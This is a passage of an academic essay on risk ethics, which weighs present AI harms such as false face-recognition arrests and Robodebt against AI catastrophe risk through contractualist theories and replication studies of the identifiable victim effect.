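Francis finds the vaccine objection persuasive but not decisive. An ex post theorist could say that vaccination was never in the interests of the hundred who die, and that their actual interests matter more than the estimate we made when we didn't know who they were. Or the theorist could argue, following Walen, that people who stand to gain from a package of benefits and risks waive their objections to the risks. On this view, the vaccine would be permissible, and so would a diagnostic tool that saves more patients than it fails, but not a system that endangers people who gain nothing from it.

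Suikkanen tries to repair the ex post view by letting people who look back on a rule object to the danger they lived under as well as the harm they suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the risk. In Frick's example, we choose between a vaccine that leaves every child with a paralysed leg and one that fails to protect about one child in a thousand, whom the virus then kills. A child with a paralysed leg can complain about the leg and about having lived under a rule that made such an injury almost certain. Suikkanen argues that together these complaints can be stronger than those of a child who dies from an unlikely failure. But this works only if the complaint about risk has enough weight to make up for how much worse death is than a paralysed leg, and he claims only that some versions of his theory give it that much.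 The argument also seems to count the leg twice, as an injury and as the danger of that injury.

### No fact about who would have died

Suppose the government saves the New Yorkers by cancelling the lottery. We could never find out which 800 people it saved, because the draw didn't take place. If the draw would have been truly random, there may be no fact about whom it would have picked. Philosophers call this *counterfactual indeterminacy*. It threatens the argument we started from, in which the victims were already definite people and we just didn't know their names.

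Hare has asked whether someone who doesn't give to charity can console himself with the thought that no person is worse off as a result. Suppose the charity would have spent his money on mosquito nets for ten villages drawn by lot from a hundred. If children in all hundred villages then die of malaria, none of their parents can truthfully say "My child would have lived if he had given", because the lot might have fallen on other villages. This is a poor consolation, because it would be equally available to a man who could have paid for nets in half of the villages and whose failure to give might have led to hundreds of extra deaths. Otsuka also rejects this kind of reasoning, and holds that the case for preventing the greater harm still stands even when there is no fact about who the victim would be.

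Much of the good that AI regulation does is probably indeterminate in this way. Whom the Detroit police would have wrongly arrested without the new rules depends on which pictures they would have searched for, and on many other choices that nobody ever made. But if AI killed everybody, there would be no doubt about who the victims were, so the only thing that may be unsettled is whether extinction would have happened without regulation.

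### Whose claim is it?

Francis's main objection to the ex post view is that it ignores the *separateness of persons*, the idea that nobody suffers the combined total of different people's losses. Opponents of unlimited aggregation usually use this idea to explain why headaches can't outweigh a death. Francis takes it to imply that only individuals have claims, and that the strength of my claim can't depend on how many other people have similar ones. He uses three lotteries to argue that ex post theorists break this rule. In each, you can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger.

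In the first case, Ted holds 99 million of the 100 million tickets, and he dies if one of his tickets comes up. He has a 99 percent chance of dying, so you must save him, however many fingers break. In the second case, 99 million people hold one ticket each. There is still a 99 percent chance that one person will die, so an ex post theorist says that you must prevent the death, again however many fingers break. In the third case, only Bill enters, with one ticket. Almost nobody would let 99 million fingers break to spare Bill a one-in-100-million chance of death. After all, we drive people with broken fingers to hospital, even though every trip slightly endangers pedestrians.

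So on the ex post view, the broken fingers count against Bill's claim when he enters the lottery alone, but not when millions of others enter with him. Bill's risk is the same in both cases, so the view makes the strength of his claim depend on how many other people enter.

She might answer that the large lottery also contains a much stronger claim, which belongs to whoever will lose. Francis asks who that person is. We could line up all 99 million people and find that each has a one-in-100-million chance of dying. Suppose the loser will be Bill. If this gave him a strong claim, he would also have had it when he entered alone with the same ticket, and what we ought to do would depend on something we couldn't know. If he has a strong claim only in the large lottery, he gets it from the presence of the others.

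Francis credits the philosopher Theron Pummer with the suggestion that perhaps somebody has the strong claim but there is no fact about who. Francis replies that each of the 99 million would definitely lack a strong claim if she entered alone. Adding other people can't give her one, so definitely none of them has it.

The argument is ingenious, but Rüger had already given ex post theorists a good reply. He quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that if you and I each have a toothache, nobody feels a double toothache. This is a reason not to add up headaches. In a mine, though, the more people who work there, the likelier it is that one of them will lose his whole life, and that loss falls on a single person. The same is true of the large lottery. Francis is right that no entrant's prospects get worse when others join, but an ex post theorist cares about the death that will almost certainly happen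 and doesn't need to know in advance who will die. She then has to give up Francis's rule about the strength of claims, and he challenges her to explain in some other way why headaches shouldn't add up. Rüger's remark looks like the beginning of an explanation.

Steuwer argues that ex post theorists who accept partial aggregation are far from having a well-defined theory. One obvious version would consider each possible outcome separately, leave out the claims that are too weak in that outcome, and add up the rest, weighted by probability. In Ted's lottery, this version would let enough broken fingers outweigh his 99 percent chance of dying, because there is a 1 percent chance that he survives anyway, and in that outcome no death competes with the broken fingers, so they count.

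### Three kinds of strength

Francis presents his own theory, which he calls "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance", in an October 2024 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He starts by observing that partial aggregationists use the strength of a claim for three purposes. *Aggregative strength* is how much a claim adds to the total once we have decided to count it. *Relevance-retaining strength* is its ability to keep counting when it competes with a stronger claim. *Irrelevance-making strength* is its ability to stop weaker claims from counting.

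Francis measures a claim's strength differently for different purposes, whereas philosophers have generally assumed that a claim which is weak for one purpose is weak for all. He measures aggregative and irrelevance-making strength by a person's expected loss, which is small if the risk is small, but relevance-retaining strength by the worst that could happen to her. A small risk of death therefore always counts beside a certain death, but it can't prevent a broken finger from counting.

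In his opening case, 100 Texans will certainly die unless we help them, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die together.

| | Each Texan | Each New Yorker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying without help | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Relevance-retaining strength | One death | One death |
| Irrelevance-making strength | One death | 1/10,000 of a death |
| Aggregative strength | One death | 1/10,000 of a death |
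| Number of people | 100 | 8,000,000 |
| Total | 100 deaths | 800 deaths |

First we ask which claims count. The strongest claim competing with a New Yorker's is a Texan's claim against certain death. The New Yorker might also die, so her claim counts, as do the Texans' claims. Then we add up the expected deaths on each side. There are 800 in New York and 100 in Texas, so we should protect New York, although there is a 99.99 percent chance that doing so will save nobody.

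Francis also has an argument for this verdict that doesn't depend on the rest of his theory. If, in the lottery that will kill 800 New Yorkers, we should save them and not Ted, then each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk must count when weighed against a certain death. Now suppose only one New Yorker is in the lottery, with the same risk as before. Whether her claim counts can't depend on how many others have similar claims, so it still counts. Finally, suppose the other New Yorkers are back in the lottery, but their fates are linked so that either all of them die or none does. Each person's risk is still one in 10,000, so each person's claim still counts.

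Most of Francis's opponents can reject one of his premises. An ex ante theorist agrees that a claim can't depend on other people's claims, but she can still insist on saving Ted. An ex post theorist agrees that we should save the 800, but she can deny that the risk to a single entrant counts as it did in the large lottery. Francis needs both premises, so his argument will persuade only people who find them plausible enough to accept its strange conclusion.

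### What Arthur should do

On Francis's theory, Arthur should fund the AI research, whereas Curran would have partial aggregationists treat the patients. Each of the 100 million citizens could die in the catastrophe, so all of their claims count. The research cuts each person's risk by five in ten million, which prevents fifty expected deaths, compared with ten if Arthur treats the patients. If the ten instead each faced six months in jail or the loss of $500, their claims would still count but would be far outweighed, so Arthur would no longer have to prevent $5,000 in total losses before protecting the country.

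Francis also avoids the problem Curran raised with the airline and the islander. The islander could die, so her claim counts, but her expected loss is too small to exclude the passengers' claims. The airline can weigh the time they save against her tiny risk and will normally be allowed to fly.

What Arthur should do depends heavily on his estimate of how much the research reduces risk. If it cuts each citizen's risk by one in ten million, it prevents ten expected deaths and is no better than treating the patients. If it cuts the risk by less, he should treat the patients. We can check whether a medicine works on ten people, but nobody can check a figure like one in ten million for a catastrophe that has never happened.

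Francis also sets no lower limit on the risks that count. A measure that cut everybody's risk by one in a billion would be worth about eight lives in a world of eight billion people, enough to outweigh seven hospital patients. Almost anyone can claim that a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and the claim would be hard to disprove. Curran can dismiss such claims however large the population is. Francis would have to show that the estimates are baseless, which is a reasonable demand but relies heavily on whoever makes the estimates.

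Measuring relevance by the worst that could happen raises another difficulty. A headache may distract a driver and so, very occasionally, kill her. If that possibility makes her whole claim relevant to a death, the pain of enough headaches could outweigh a death after all. The natural fix is to separate the pain from the risk and count only the risk. If one headache in a billion is fatal, ten billion headaches would mean ten expected deaths, and it isn't absurd to say that these outweigh one.

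### Migraines and random deaths

The philosopher Joe Horton has raised an objection to Francis and to ex ante theorists generally. Suppose we can prevent either the death of one Californian, chosen at random from the whole state, or a migraine for everyone in Texas. If a migraine is bad enough and Texas has enough people, Francis has to prevent the migraines, because each Californian's expected loss is too small to stop them from counting. Yet if we knew which Californian would die, Francis would save her rather than prevent any number of migraines. Horton finds it bizarre to give an identified life absolute priority over trivial harms but not to give a statistical life the same priority.

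Francis replies that an identified person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint against being abandoned, and that no individual has such a complaint before a random draw. He also thinks our ordinary judgements support this distinction. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and in-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 percent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people conclude that airlines should remove the screens. But if the factories making them leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, we would be much more inclined to stop production.

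The example shows that we react differently, but this may be partly because we have never thought about the pollution. A reader who accepts that an unknown victim loses as much as a known one may feel that airlines should give the 100 to 330 deaths more attention. Francis's theory treats statistical and identified lives equally when we compare deaths with deaths, but not when we compare deaths with trivial harms.

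This matters for AI because its benefits are often small and widely spread. Suppose an image generator amuses hundreds of millions of users, and pollution from the power stations that run it kills one person a year, but no one can predict whom. Francis would let the amusement count, and with enough users it would outweigh the death. If the same pollution were sure to kill a particular asthmatic child, the amusement would not outweigh the death. So an argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously also gives some support to accepting small risks for convenience. Francis suggests that anyone who can't accept this should reconsider his rule that a claim's strength never depends on other people's claims.

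### Who is Superman?

The last objection he considers is that a person's risk can depend on how we describe her. A virus has infected a whole city. It will kill Superman and do everyone else substantial harm, though slightly too little to count beside a certain death. You know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, and think each equally likely. You can cure either Superman or everyone else, but not both. If we assign claims by legal name, Kent and Wayne each have a 50 percent chance of death, so the other people's harms count and you should cure them. If we assign a claim to "Superman", he is certain to die, so nobody else's harm counts and you should cure him.

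Steuwer's general answer is to describe people by how much they stand to lose: the person who loses most, the person who loses second most, and so on. Francis rejects this because it brings back the strong claim of "whoever will lose". He suggests instead describing people so that each person's claim matches her own assessment of her risk. This fits the idea, shared by partial aggregationists and contractualists, that we should consider a choice from each person's point of view in turn.

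His solution covers only cases where the people at risk know as much as the person deciding, and he leaves the others open. The Superman case is one of them, since Superman knows who he is. Decisions about AI will often involve unequal knowledge too. A company that has tested its model may know much more about its dangers than the public does, and an agency that has run its software on old records may know that people with irregular wages will lose their benefits while those people feel safe. If we used only the victims' own estimates of their risk, a company could weaken their claims by telling them nothing.

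## Whether the preference for identified victims is a bias

Forrest Landry, who writes about the danger that AI will cause human extinction, thinks people respond more strongly to known victims because of a flaw in how they judge risk. He lists the identifiable victim effect among the psychological biases that distort judgements about extinction. According to *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, an adaptation of his essay on the forum LessWrong, anyone who wants to assess the risk correctly has to know these biases and counteract them.

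Remmelt (2023), in *Anchoring focalism and the Identifiable victim effect*, posted Landry's entry on the effect. Landry defines it as a tendency to respond more strongly to one identified person at risk than to a large group. He thinks people who do this are substituting quick intuition for slow analysis, because a visible case is easier to think about than a future catastrophe whose details nobody knows. He adds that when someone mentions extinction to intelligent friends, they tend to think only of their own lives, such as how they would prefer to die. (That reaction has little to do with identified victims, unless we count ourselves among them.)

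The preference for identified victims is a bias only if people really care more about a victim because she has been identified, and are wrong to do so. Psychologists have been testing the first condition since the 1990s.

### Why a known victim might move us more

*Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes four differences between identified and statistical victims, any of which could make people care more about an identified victim. We usually know vivid details about her. She is certain to be harmed without help, while the number of statistical victims may be higher or lower than we expect. We usually decide whether to help her after something has gone wrong, but decide on safety measures beforehand. Finally, she is her entire *reference group*, the people among whom we count victims. For example, if 120 people are likely to die in plane crashes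 this year, they are 120 out of millions of passengers, but after a crash that kills all 120 people on board, the victims are the whole reference group.

The researchers wrote pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in only one of these ways, and showed them to 127 people, mostly students. In one pair, a road safety programme would save either exactly 25 of the 50,000 people who die in US traffic each year or all 25 who die at a particular interchange. Eighty-six people rated the importance of each scenario without seeing the pair side by side. The table shows how many of them rated one scenario higher than the other.

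| Scenario closer to an identified victim | Compared with | Rated the first higher | Rated the second higher | Rated them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A young secretary hurt on her way to see her parents | An anonymous person with the same injuries | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Ten certain deaths | Ten expected deaths | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Saving 25 of 25 people | Saving 25 of 50,000 people | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| A person already exposed to a poison | A person about to be exposed | 12 | 24 | 50 |

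The other 41 people chose between the scenarios in each pair side by side, which shows whether people stand by a preference once they notice what it depends on. The preference for saving 25 out of 25 remained, with 21 people for it and three against. The preference for preventing certain deaths mostly disappeared, with 11 for it and eight against. Jenni and Loewenstein also suspected that blame had influenced the ratings. The food company looked more at fault in the scenario with certain deaths, where it had sold contaminated yogurt, than in the other, where its customers had a little-known allergy.

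In a second study, 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport imagined that they ran a hospital and had refused to pay for something with a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child, who then died. They felt more responsible if they had refused an experimental treatment for a child already in the hospital than if they had refused to screen the whole community for lead. This is the identifiable victim effect, but the two cases differ in all four ways at once. When the researchers varied the differences separately, only the reference group seemed to matter, and its effect fell just short of statistical significance. Adding a description and a photograph of a man trapped by an earthquake did not reliably increase support for closing a motorway to protect him.

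Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the whole identified victim effect might come from the proportion of people saved. They were uneasy about this because we can choose almost any reference group. They found it hard to defend treating a vaccine that will kill ten people who have an undetectable sensitivity to it differently from one that will kill ten people at random. Steuwer defends that distinction because the sensitive people are certain to die if they get the vaccine, while the others die by bad luck.

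Their explanation doesn't help Landry much. If people cared mainly about the proportion of a group that dies, extinction should alarm them more than anything else, because it would kill everyone in every group. But someone could also describe a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction as a tiny risk to each person, which makes the proportion look small. Because both descriptions are accurate, reference groups make a poor basis for policy.

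### Rokia and the statistics

In the best-known experiments, people earned $5 by answering a survey about technology and could then give some of it away, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her photograph. Others read figures on food shortages affecting millions of Africans. According to a summary in *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on how charts affect empathy, people gave most when they read about Rokia alone. Those who saw her story together with the statistics gave almost as little as those who saw only the statistics.

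Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, then taught people about the discrepancy, and those people gave less to the identified child but no more to the statistical victims. If people respond to AI harms the same way, Landry's list could make them less concerned about a man jailed after a false face match without making them more concerned about extinction.

Rokia's story differs from the statistics in more than her name. Readers of the statistics saw no picture, and they were thinking about millions of people whom $5 could hardly help. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports an earlier experiment that avoided these differences by letting participants compensate others who had lost money. Participants were more willing to do so when the losers had already been determined than when the losers were about to be, although they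 learned nothing personal about anyone. In a field study of charitable giving, people likewise gave more when the victim had already been chosen.

The people who had already lost in this experiment were fixed but unknown victims. Participants who favoured them may have been drawing Steuwer's distinction between the doomed and the luckless, which doesn't depend on knowing who the victims are.

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov also varied the number of victims. Their participants read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug, with or without names and pictures. In *The identified victim effect* (2005), they reported that identifying a single child made people willing to give more, while identifying the members of a group had essentially no effect. People also felt the most distress when they read about a single, identified child. If this is right, a long list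 of the Australians with unlawful Robodebts would not have moved people, and a campaigner would have had to pick one of them, as campaigners usually do.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The effect looks much weaker when all the experiments are combined. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis, which Raiyan (2026) summarises in *Narrative over Numbers*, pooled 41 results from 22 experiments. Identifying a single victim raised giving by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary), while identifying a group made almost no difference. If we picked one person who had read about a single identified victim and one who had read about an unidentified victim, the first would be more generous about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

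Then Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated one of the experiments from *Sympathy and callousness* with a large sample and hypothetical donations. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results. They found no effect, and estimated that identification explained none of the variation in what people gave, with a margin of error that allowed for at most 0.3 percent. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in a public record of replications lists the outcome as "failed". The result excludes a large effect but not the one that Lee and Feeley found, since a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would explain only about 0.25 percent of the variation.

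Maier and his colleagues also reanalysed the experiments that Lee and Feeley had collected, allowing for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The average effect fell almost to zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that their method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, once through its starting assumptions about the likely size of an effect and again through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect. A result near zero is therefore not enough to show that there is no effect. But most of the evidence is now against the claim that the effect is large and general.

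Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to replicate when another team repeated their experiment in 2019 with 1,835 Americans. On average, people offered about $3 of a hypothetical $5, whether they read about one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and pictures. Many offered the full $5, so the limit may have hidden some differences. Participants did offer less when the researchers gave the children Russian names and described them as Russian. Identifying a victim can also reveal where she comes from, and some people will help her less for that reason.

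Other results are similarly mixed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many, and found no difference in donations, volunteering or support for policies. In several studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or story about a child affected people's emotions without making them more willing to donate. In one, parents' letter to a child who had died of cancer moved readers more than a description of a hospital's work did, but they were willing to give less. *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) found that people gave more to identified victims, but only when the researchers had put the donors in a bad mood.

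These failures are a problem for both sides of the philosophical dispute. Landry can't assume that people generally suffer from the bias. But defenders of priority for identified victims often appeal to an intuition they take to be widely shared, and it may not be. Even in Jenni and Loewenstein's first study, 35 of the 40 people who compared the secretary directly with the anonymous person said it was equally important to save each of them.

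One could reply that a brief description on a questionnaire is very different from weeks of news about a child in a well, and no experiment has come close to reproducing the response to Jessica McClure. But we remember her because her case attracted so much attention. Most children in danger also have names, and those names don't bring in donations from strangers.

### Language models and the same choice

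Raiyan also gave versions of these experiments to 16 language models, since charities and governments may use such systems to assess requests for help. Across ten experiments and 51,955 responses, the models read about victims and decided how much of an imaginary $5 to give them. In the basic experiment they gave an average of $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to statistical ones, but the models differed widely. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave $4.36 to the identified victim and $3.18 to statistical ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave less to the identified victim ($3.27) than to statistical ones ($3.95).

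Asking a model to reason step by step increased the preference for the identified victim, and only an instruction to think about lives saved per dollar removed it. When Raiyan explained the effect to the models beforehand, they gave as much as before to the identified victim and 18 cents less to the statistical ones. He also added details to a description of "a person in need" one at a time. The child's age raised giving by 38 cents. Her sex, name and home town then lowered it, and only a full story raised it again. At least for these models, a name alone didn't produce the effect.

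Raiyan says that the effect is about twice as strong in models as in people, but the comparison is shaky. He measures the effect relative to how much the answers vary, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can get a very large score from a small difference. The average difference was 27 cents. The models could also define the effect more than nine times out of ten when asked, and they had presumably seen the story of Rokia, his main example, in training, so they may partly have been reproducing a famous experiment. His results are a good reason not to let a language model divide up an aid budget without checking how it responds to stories. We can learn little from them about whether people are biased, and nothing about whether a preference for identified victims is correct.

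### Stories about AI harms

One experiment, led by Tabi Ward and described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, did use harms from AI. Its 1,794 participants, in the US, the UK and Australia, each read a short story about biased face recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. One version of each story followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story increased people's concern about AI, but those about an individual increased it more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, which the researchers say explained the difference.

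The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the victims in the other stories, she was imaginary, and the attack was set in the future. A writer can therefore invent an identified victim for a possible catastrophe, and readers may then worry about it more than about a real false arrest. This undermines the idea that the effect always favours present harms, and shows how easily either side could exploit it. One reader of the post doubted that the method would work for human extinction, where specific scenarios seem to backfire.

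The study measured how much people worried and did not ask them to choose between helping one group and another. Stories about one person also differ from statistics in ways other than identification, since a single scene is easier to picture. Concern can also rise without any individual victim. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that the public worries more about AI when campaigners talk about harms close at hand, such as disruption to employment, than about extinction. Most of the people who would lose their jobs are statistical victims.

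A writer can describe an individual without misleading anyone. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot what might bias a newspaper reader, includes the identifiable victim effect. It counts a personal story as a problem only when the story replaces the overall figures. By that standard, an article about Robert Williams would be fair if it also gave the ACLU's count of arrests like his. The experiments with Rokia suggest that such an article might raise less money than one that told only his story.

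### Does a bad cause make a judgement wrong?

Suppose that the effect is real and vividness causes it. A critic can then argue that we feel the man in jail matters more than the people a catastrophe might kill because we have seen his photograph and heard his daughters speak. Since a photograph has no bearing on how strong his claim is, and we would have felt the same if his claim had been weak, the critic concludes that the feeling is no evidence that his claim is stronger. Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*, because it undermines a belief by explaining where it comes from. Jenni and Loewenstein similarly say that a policy of giving priority to familiar victims would amount to letting media coverage decide who gets help.

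The argument holds only if vividness causes the preference, which is uncertain. Ward's study supports this explanation, as does *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, which found that identification affected donations mainly by helping people picture the victim and so feel sympathy. But Jenni and Loewenstein found that vividness made no difference. Sabato and Kogut's result suggests another way to debunk the preference, because it is hard to believe that what we owe strangers depends on whether we feel gloomy.

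The standard reply is that a judgement can have a bad cause and still be correct. A juror might vote to convict a man because he reminds her of someone who once robbed her. That is a bad reason, but his fingerprints on the safe are still evidence against him. Similarly, Frick's argument for treating AIDS patients rests on how much each patient stands to lose, which is the same whether or not anyone has seen their faces. To refute Frick, a critic has to answer that argument, as Rüger tries to do.

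This reply is sound but limited. Philosophers test their theories against reactions to examples, and vividness could distort those reactions as well. Many of the examples put a named person on one side and a crowd on the other. We should therefore be a little suspicious when our sympathies go to the named person, and more confident when they go to the crowd anyway. In Francis's lottery, for instance, we could save Ted or 800 unnamed New Yorkers, and most of us would save the New Yorkers. If identification biases us, it does so in Ted's favor, which makes Francis's verdict look stronger.

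The gap between our responses to Rokia and to the statistics also doesn't show which response is mistaken. Perhaps people feel about the right amount of sympathy for her and far too little for everyone else. Small and her colleagues found that careful thought made people discount their sympathy for her without creating any for the others, which hardly looks like a correction. Still, a government dividing a fixed budget would reach the same answer whether it raised its concern for the others or lowered its concern for her until the two matched, because only the relative weights matter.

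### What the donation experiments leave out

The larger difficulty for Landry is that the experiments only partly resemble the AI debate. They keep people's need roughly the same and vary how much we know about the victims. Rokia is hungry, and so are the millions in the statistics. A false arrest and a possible catastrophe also differ in certainty, injustice and the number of people affected, and a preference for the arrested man could come from any of these differences. Even if experiments proved that a name makes people irrationally generous, a preference for somebody who has been wronged could still be rational.

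Injustice is probably the most important of these differences. The donors in these experiments had not made anyone hungry or ill, so they owed the children help at most, whereas Detroit owed Robert Williams redress. The yogurt scenarios are weak evidence that people notice fault even when researchers don't intend them to. Gebru and her colleagues were talking about groups, for which Lee and Feeley found almost no identifiable victim effect.

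It is less clear whether giving certain harms more weight than uncertain ones is a bias. In Jenni and Loewenstein's first study, hardly any preference for certain deaths remained in the group that saw the two scenarios together, so many of the other people who rated certain deaths higher would presumably have dropped the preference if they had seen both. This suggests that some of our concern for certain harms is a bias too. But the researchers told everyone in that study that the expected deaths were equal. The probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed, so a person who gives priority to harms that have already happened may just think that the probability is very low.

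Landry's charge applies to a legislator who votes for limits on face recognition because she can't stop thinking about Williams, even though the limits won't help him, and who would ignore an equally common error that had never made the news. It doesn't apply to someone who would support the same limits after reading a table of error rates.

### A test that changes only the name

No published experiment seems to have tested whether identification alone affects how people rank AI harms. Designing one along the lines of Small and Loewenstein's study would not be difficult.

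Suppose participants read that an agency's software will wrongly stop one person's benefits next week, costing her $500. The software has already selected her from 1,000 claimants. Each participant has $5 of real money and can give some of it towards checking the decision, which would prevent the error. Half learn the claimant's name, and the other half learn only that her name is in the file. The harm, its probability, the number of victims and the agency's fault are the same for both groups.

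A name suggests a person's sex and origins, so the researchers should draw a new one at random from the list for each participant. A third group should see only a case number, and no group should see a photograph or a story. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as Lee and Feeley's, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or some 4,700 in all.

They could then make the case more like a catastrophe, one step at a time. In one version, the software would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, but the records would already show whom it would harm if it did. In another, a fault in an AI system that runs a town's water supply would poison all 400 residents or none. Some participants would see a list of the residents' names and others just the number. The risk to each resident would be the same whether or not participants saw the names. A further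 version could keep the name hidden and vary whether the agency had ignored a warning or made an error that nobody could have foreseen.

If people gave more to the named claimant than to the unnamed one, certainty, injustice and numbers could not explain the difference, and Landry would have good evidence of a bias. Frick might still defend the participants if finding out who the unnamed claimant is would be too expensive. The researchers could remove this defence by letting participants in the unnamed group look up the claimant's name for free with one click. None of the philosophers discussed so far would then have grounds for treating the two claimants differently.

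If the name made no difference but the agency's negligence did, people who put present AI harms first would more likely be responding to injustice. The researchers could check this by then asking participants to divide public money between preventing false arrests and reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. If Landry is right, people who give most to the named claimant should also give most to preventing false arrests.

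## How much is at stake for one person on each side

An experiment like this could show whether people respond to a name, but not how the claimant's claim compares in strength with that of someone an AI catastrophe might kill. On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim is the amount by which a measure lowers her risk, multiplied by how much she would lose if the harm happened. Arthur had to treat the ten patients because his gift lowered each citizen's risk of death by only five in ten million. If it had lowered the risk by one in three, the citizens' claims would have been very hard to dismiss.

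### The break-even reduction

Suppose a benefits agency has sent a woman a false debt of $3,000, and a lawyer can certainly get it cancelled. Her claim to the lawyer's help is worth $3,000. A citizen's claim to a measure against catastrophe is worth the reduction in that citizen's risk of death multiplied by the value of a statistical life. The two claims are equal when the reduction in risk equals the money value of the present harm divided by the value of a statistical life.

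At an illustrative $12 million per statistical life, the break-even reduction in the risk of death is 3,000 ÷ 12,000,000, or one in 4,000. Arthur's reduction of five in ten million is worth $6 to each citizen. A reduction of one in 10,000 is worth $1,200, so the woman with the debt still comes first. If the lawyer had only an even chance of winning, her claim would be worth half as much and the break-even would be one in 8,000.

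The US Department of Transportation updates the figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for prices and incomes. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and is $14.2 million for 2025. Officials disagree about the method. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, partly because it differed from other agencies' guidance and might look like a way to inflate the benefits of regulation. The choice of figure matters less here than the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe. The $3,000 debt breaks even at a chance of about one in 4,700 with the $14.2 million figure and one in 3,000 with the $9.1 million figure, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of many thousands.

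### What money leaves out

Money is still a poor measure of the woman's claim. A benefit recipient with no savings may have to miss rent to repay $3,000, while a surgeon would hardly notice the loss. If it hurts her as much as losing $30,000 would hurt the average person, the break-even rises to one in 400. An economist might even count the debt as no cost to society, since the government gains what she loses. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy called Robodebt "a shameful chapter", mainly because the state had demanded money it had no legal right to.

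A false arrest is even harder to price. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 after he spent 30 hours in detention. At $12 million per statistical life, that sum corresponds to a one-in-40 risk of death, which hardly anyone would accept to avoid 30 hours in a cell. The A$112 million that the Australian government first paid in compensation would come to about A$260 for each of the 433,000 people it wrongly billed. Such sums depend on what a defendant fears in court and how many people share the payment, so they are a poor measure of how much anyone lost.

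A better measure is the risk of death a person would accept to avoid the harm. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail. Someone with forty years left to live, who thought six months in jail was as bad as losing six months of life, would accept a risk of up to one in 80 to avoid it. She might accept a higher risk if she also expected to lose her job, as Williams did. Even that higher risk leaves out Williams's claim to redress from the police.

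### The chance of a false arrest or a false debt

People not yet harmed by any system face only a chance of harm, so on this side too we have to multiply the harm by its probability. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false face match between February 2019 and August 2025, or about two a year. In a country of about 340 million people, the average person's chance of such an arrest is about one in 170 million a year.

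Some people face a higher risk. Most of the 14 are Black. Even if all of them were, two arrests a year among some 45 million Black Americans would put each person's yearly risk at about one in 22 million. Detroit's police made three of the arrests between 2019 and 2023. In a city of about 640,000, that is a yearly risk of roughly one in a million per resident, though the estimate is crude, partly because Robert Williams lived outside the city.

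The ACLU's count is a minimum, so the true chances must be higher. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2024, is not among the 14. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a supermarket manager in Florida whose name reporters withheld so that he could find work. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police practice, knew of at least 16 cases by September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. In the same article, an ACLU lawyer says that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815*, which draws on a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that some defendants didn't know face recognition had played a part in their arrest. The average American would face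 a five-in-ten-million chance of such an arrest each year only if there were 170 a year, 85 times the known rate.

A false Robodebt was far more common. From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, or about 98,000 a year. *Australia's welfare 2019 data insights* (2019), from AIHW, the country's health and welfare statistics agency, counts 2.3 million people aged 18 to 64 on income support in 2018, which gives a yearly chance of one in 23. Austaxpolicy, a tax-policy blog, counts about 2.6 million working-age recipients and 2.7 million pensioners in 2016. For that wider group, the yearly chance was one in 54. Both estimates are a little high because people move on and off benefits, so more people claimed over the four years than on any one day.

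The chance of getting a notice was higher than the chance of ending up with an unlawful debt. According to the Parliament of Australia, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week between November 2016 and March 2017, and the program affected at least 200,000 people in that time. That is about one in 26 of the wider group.

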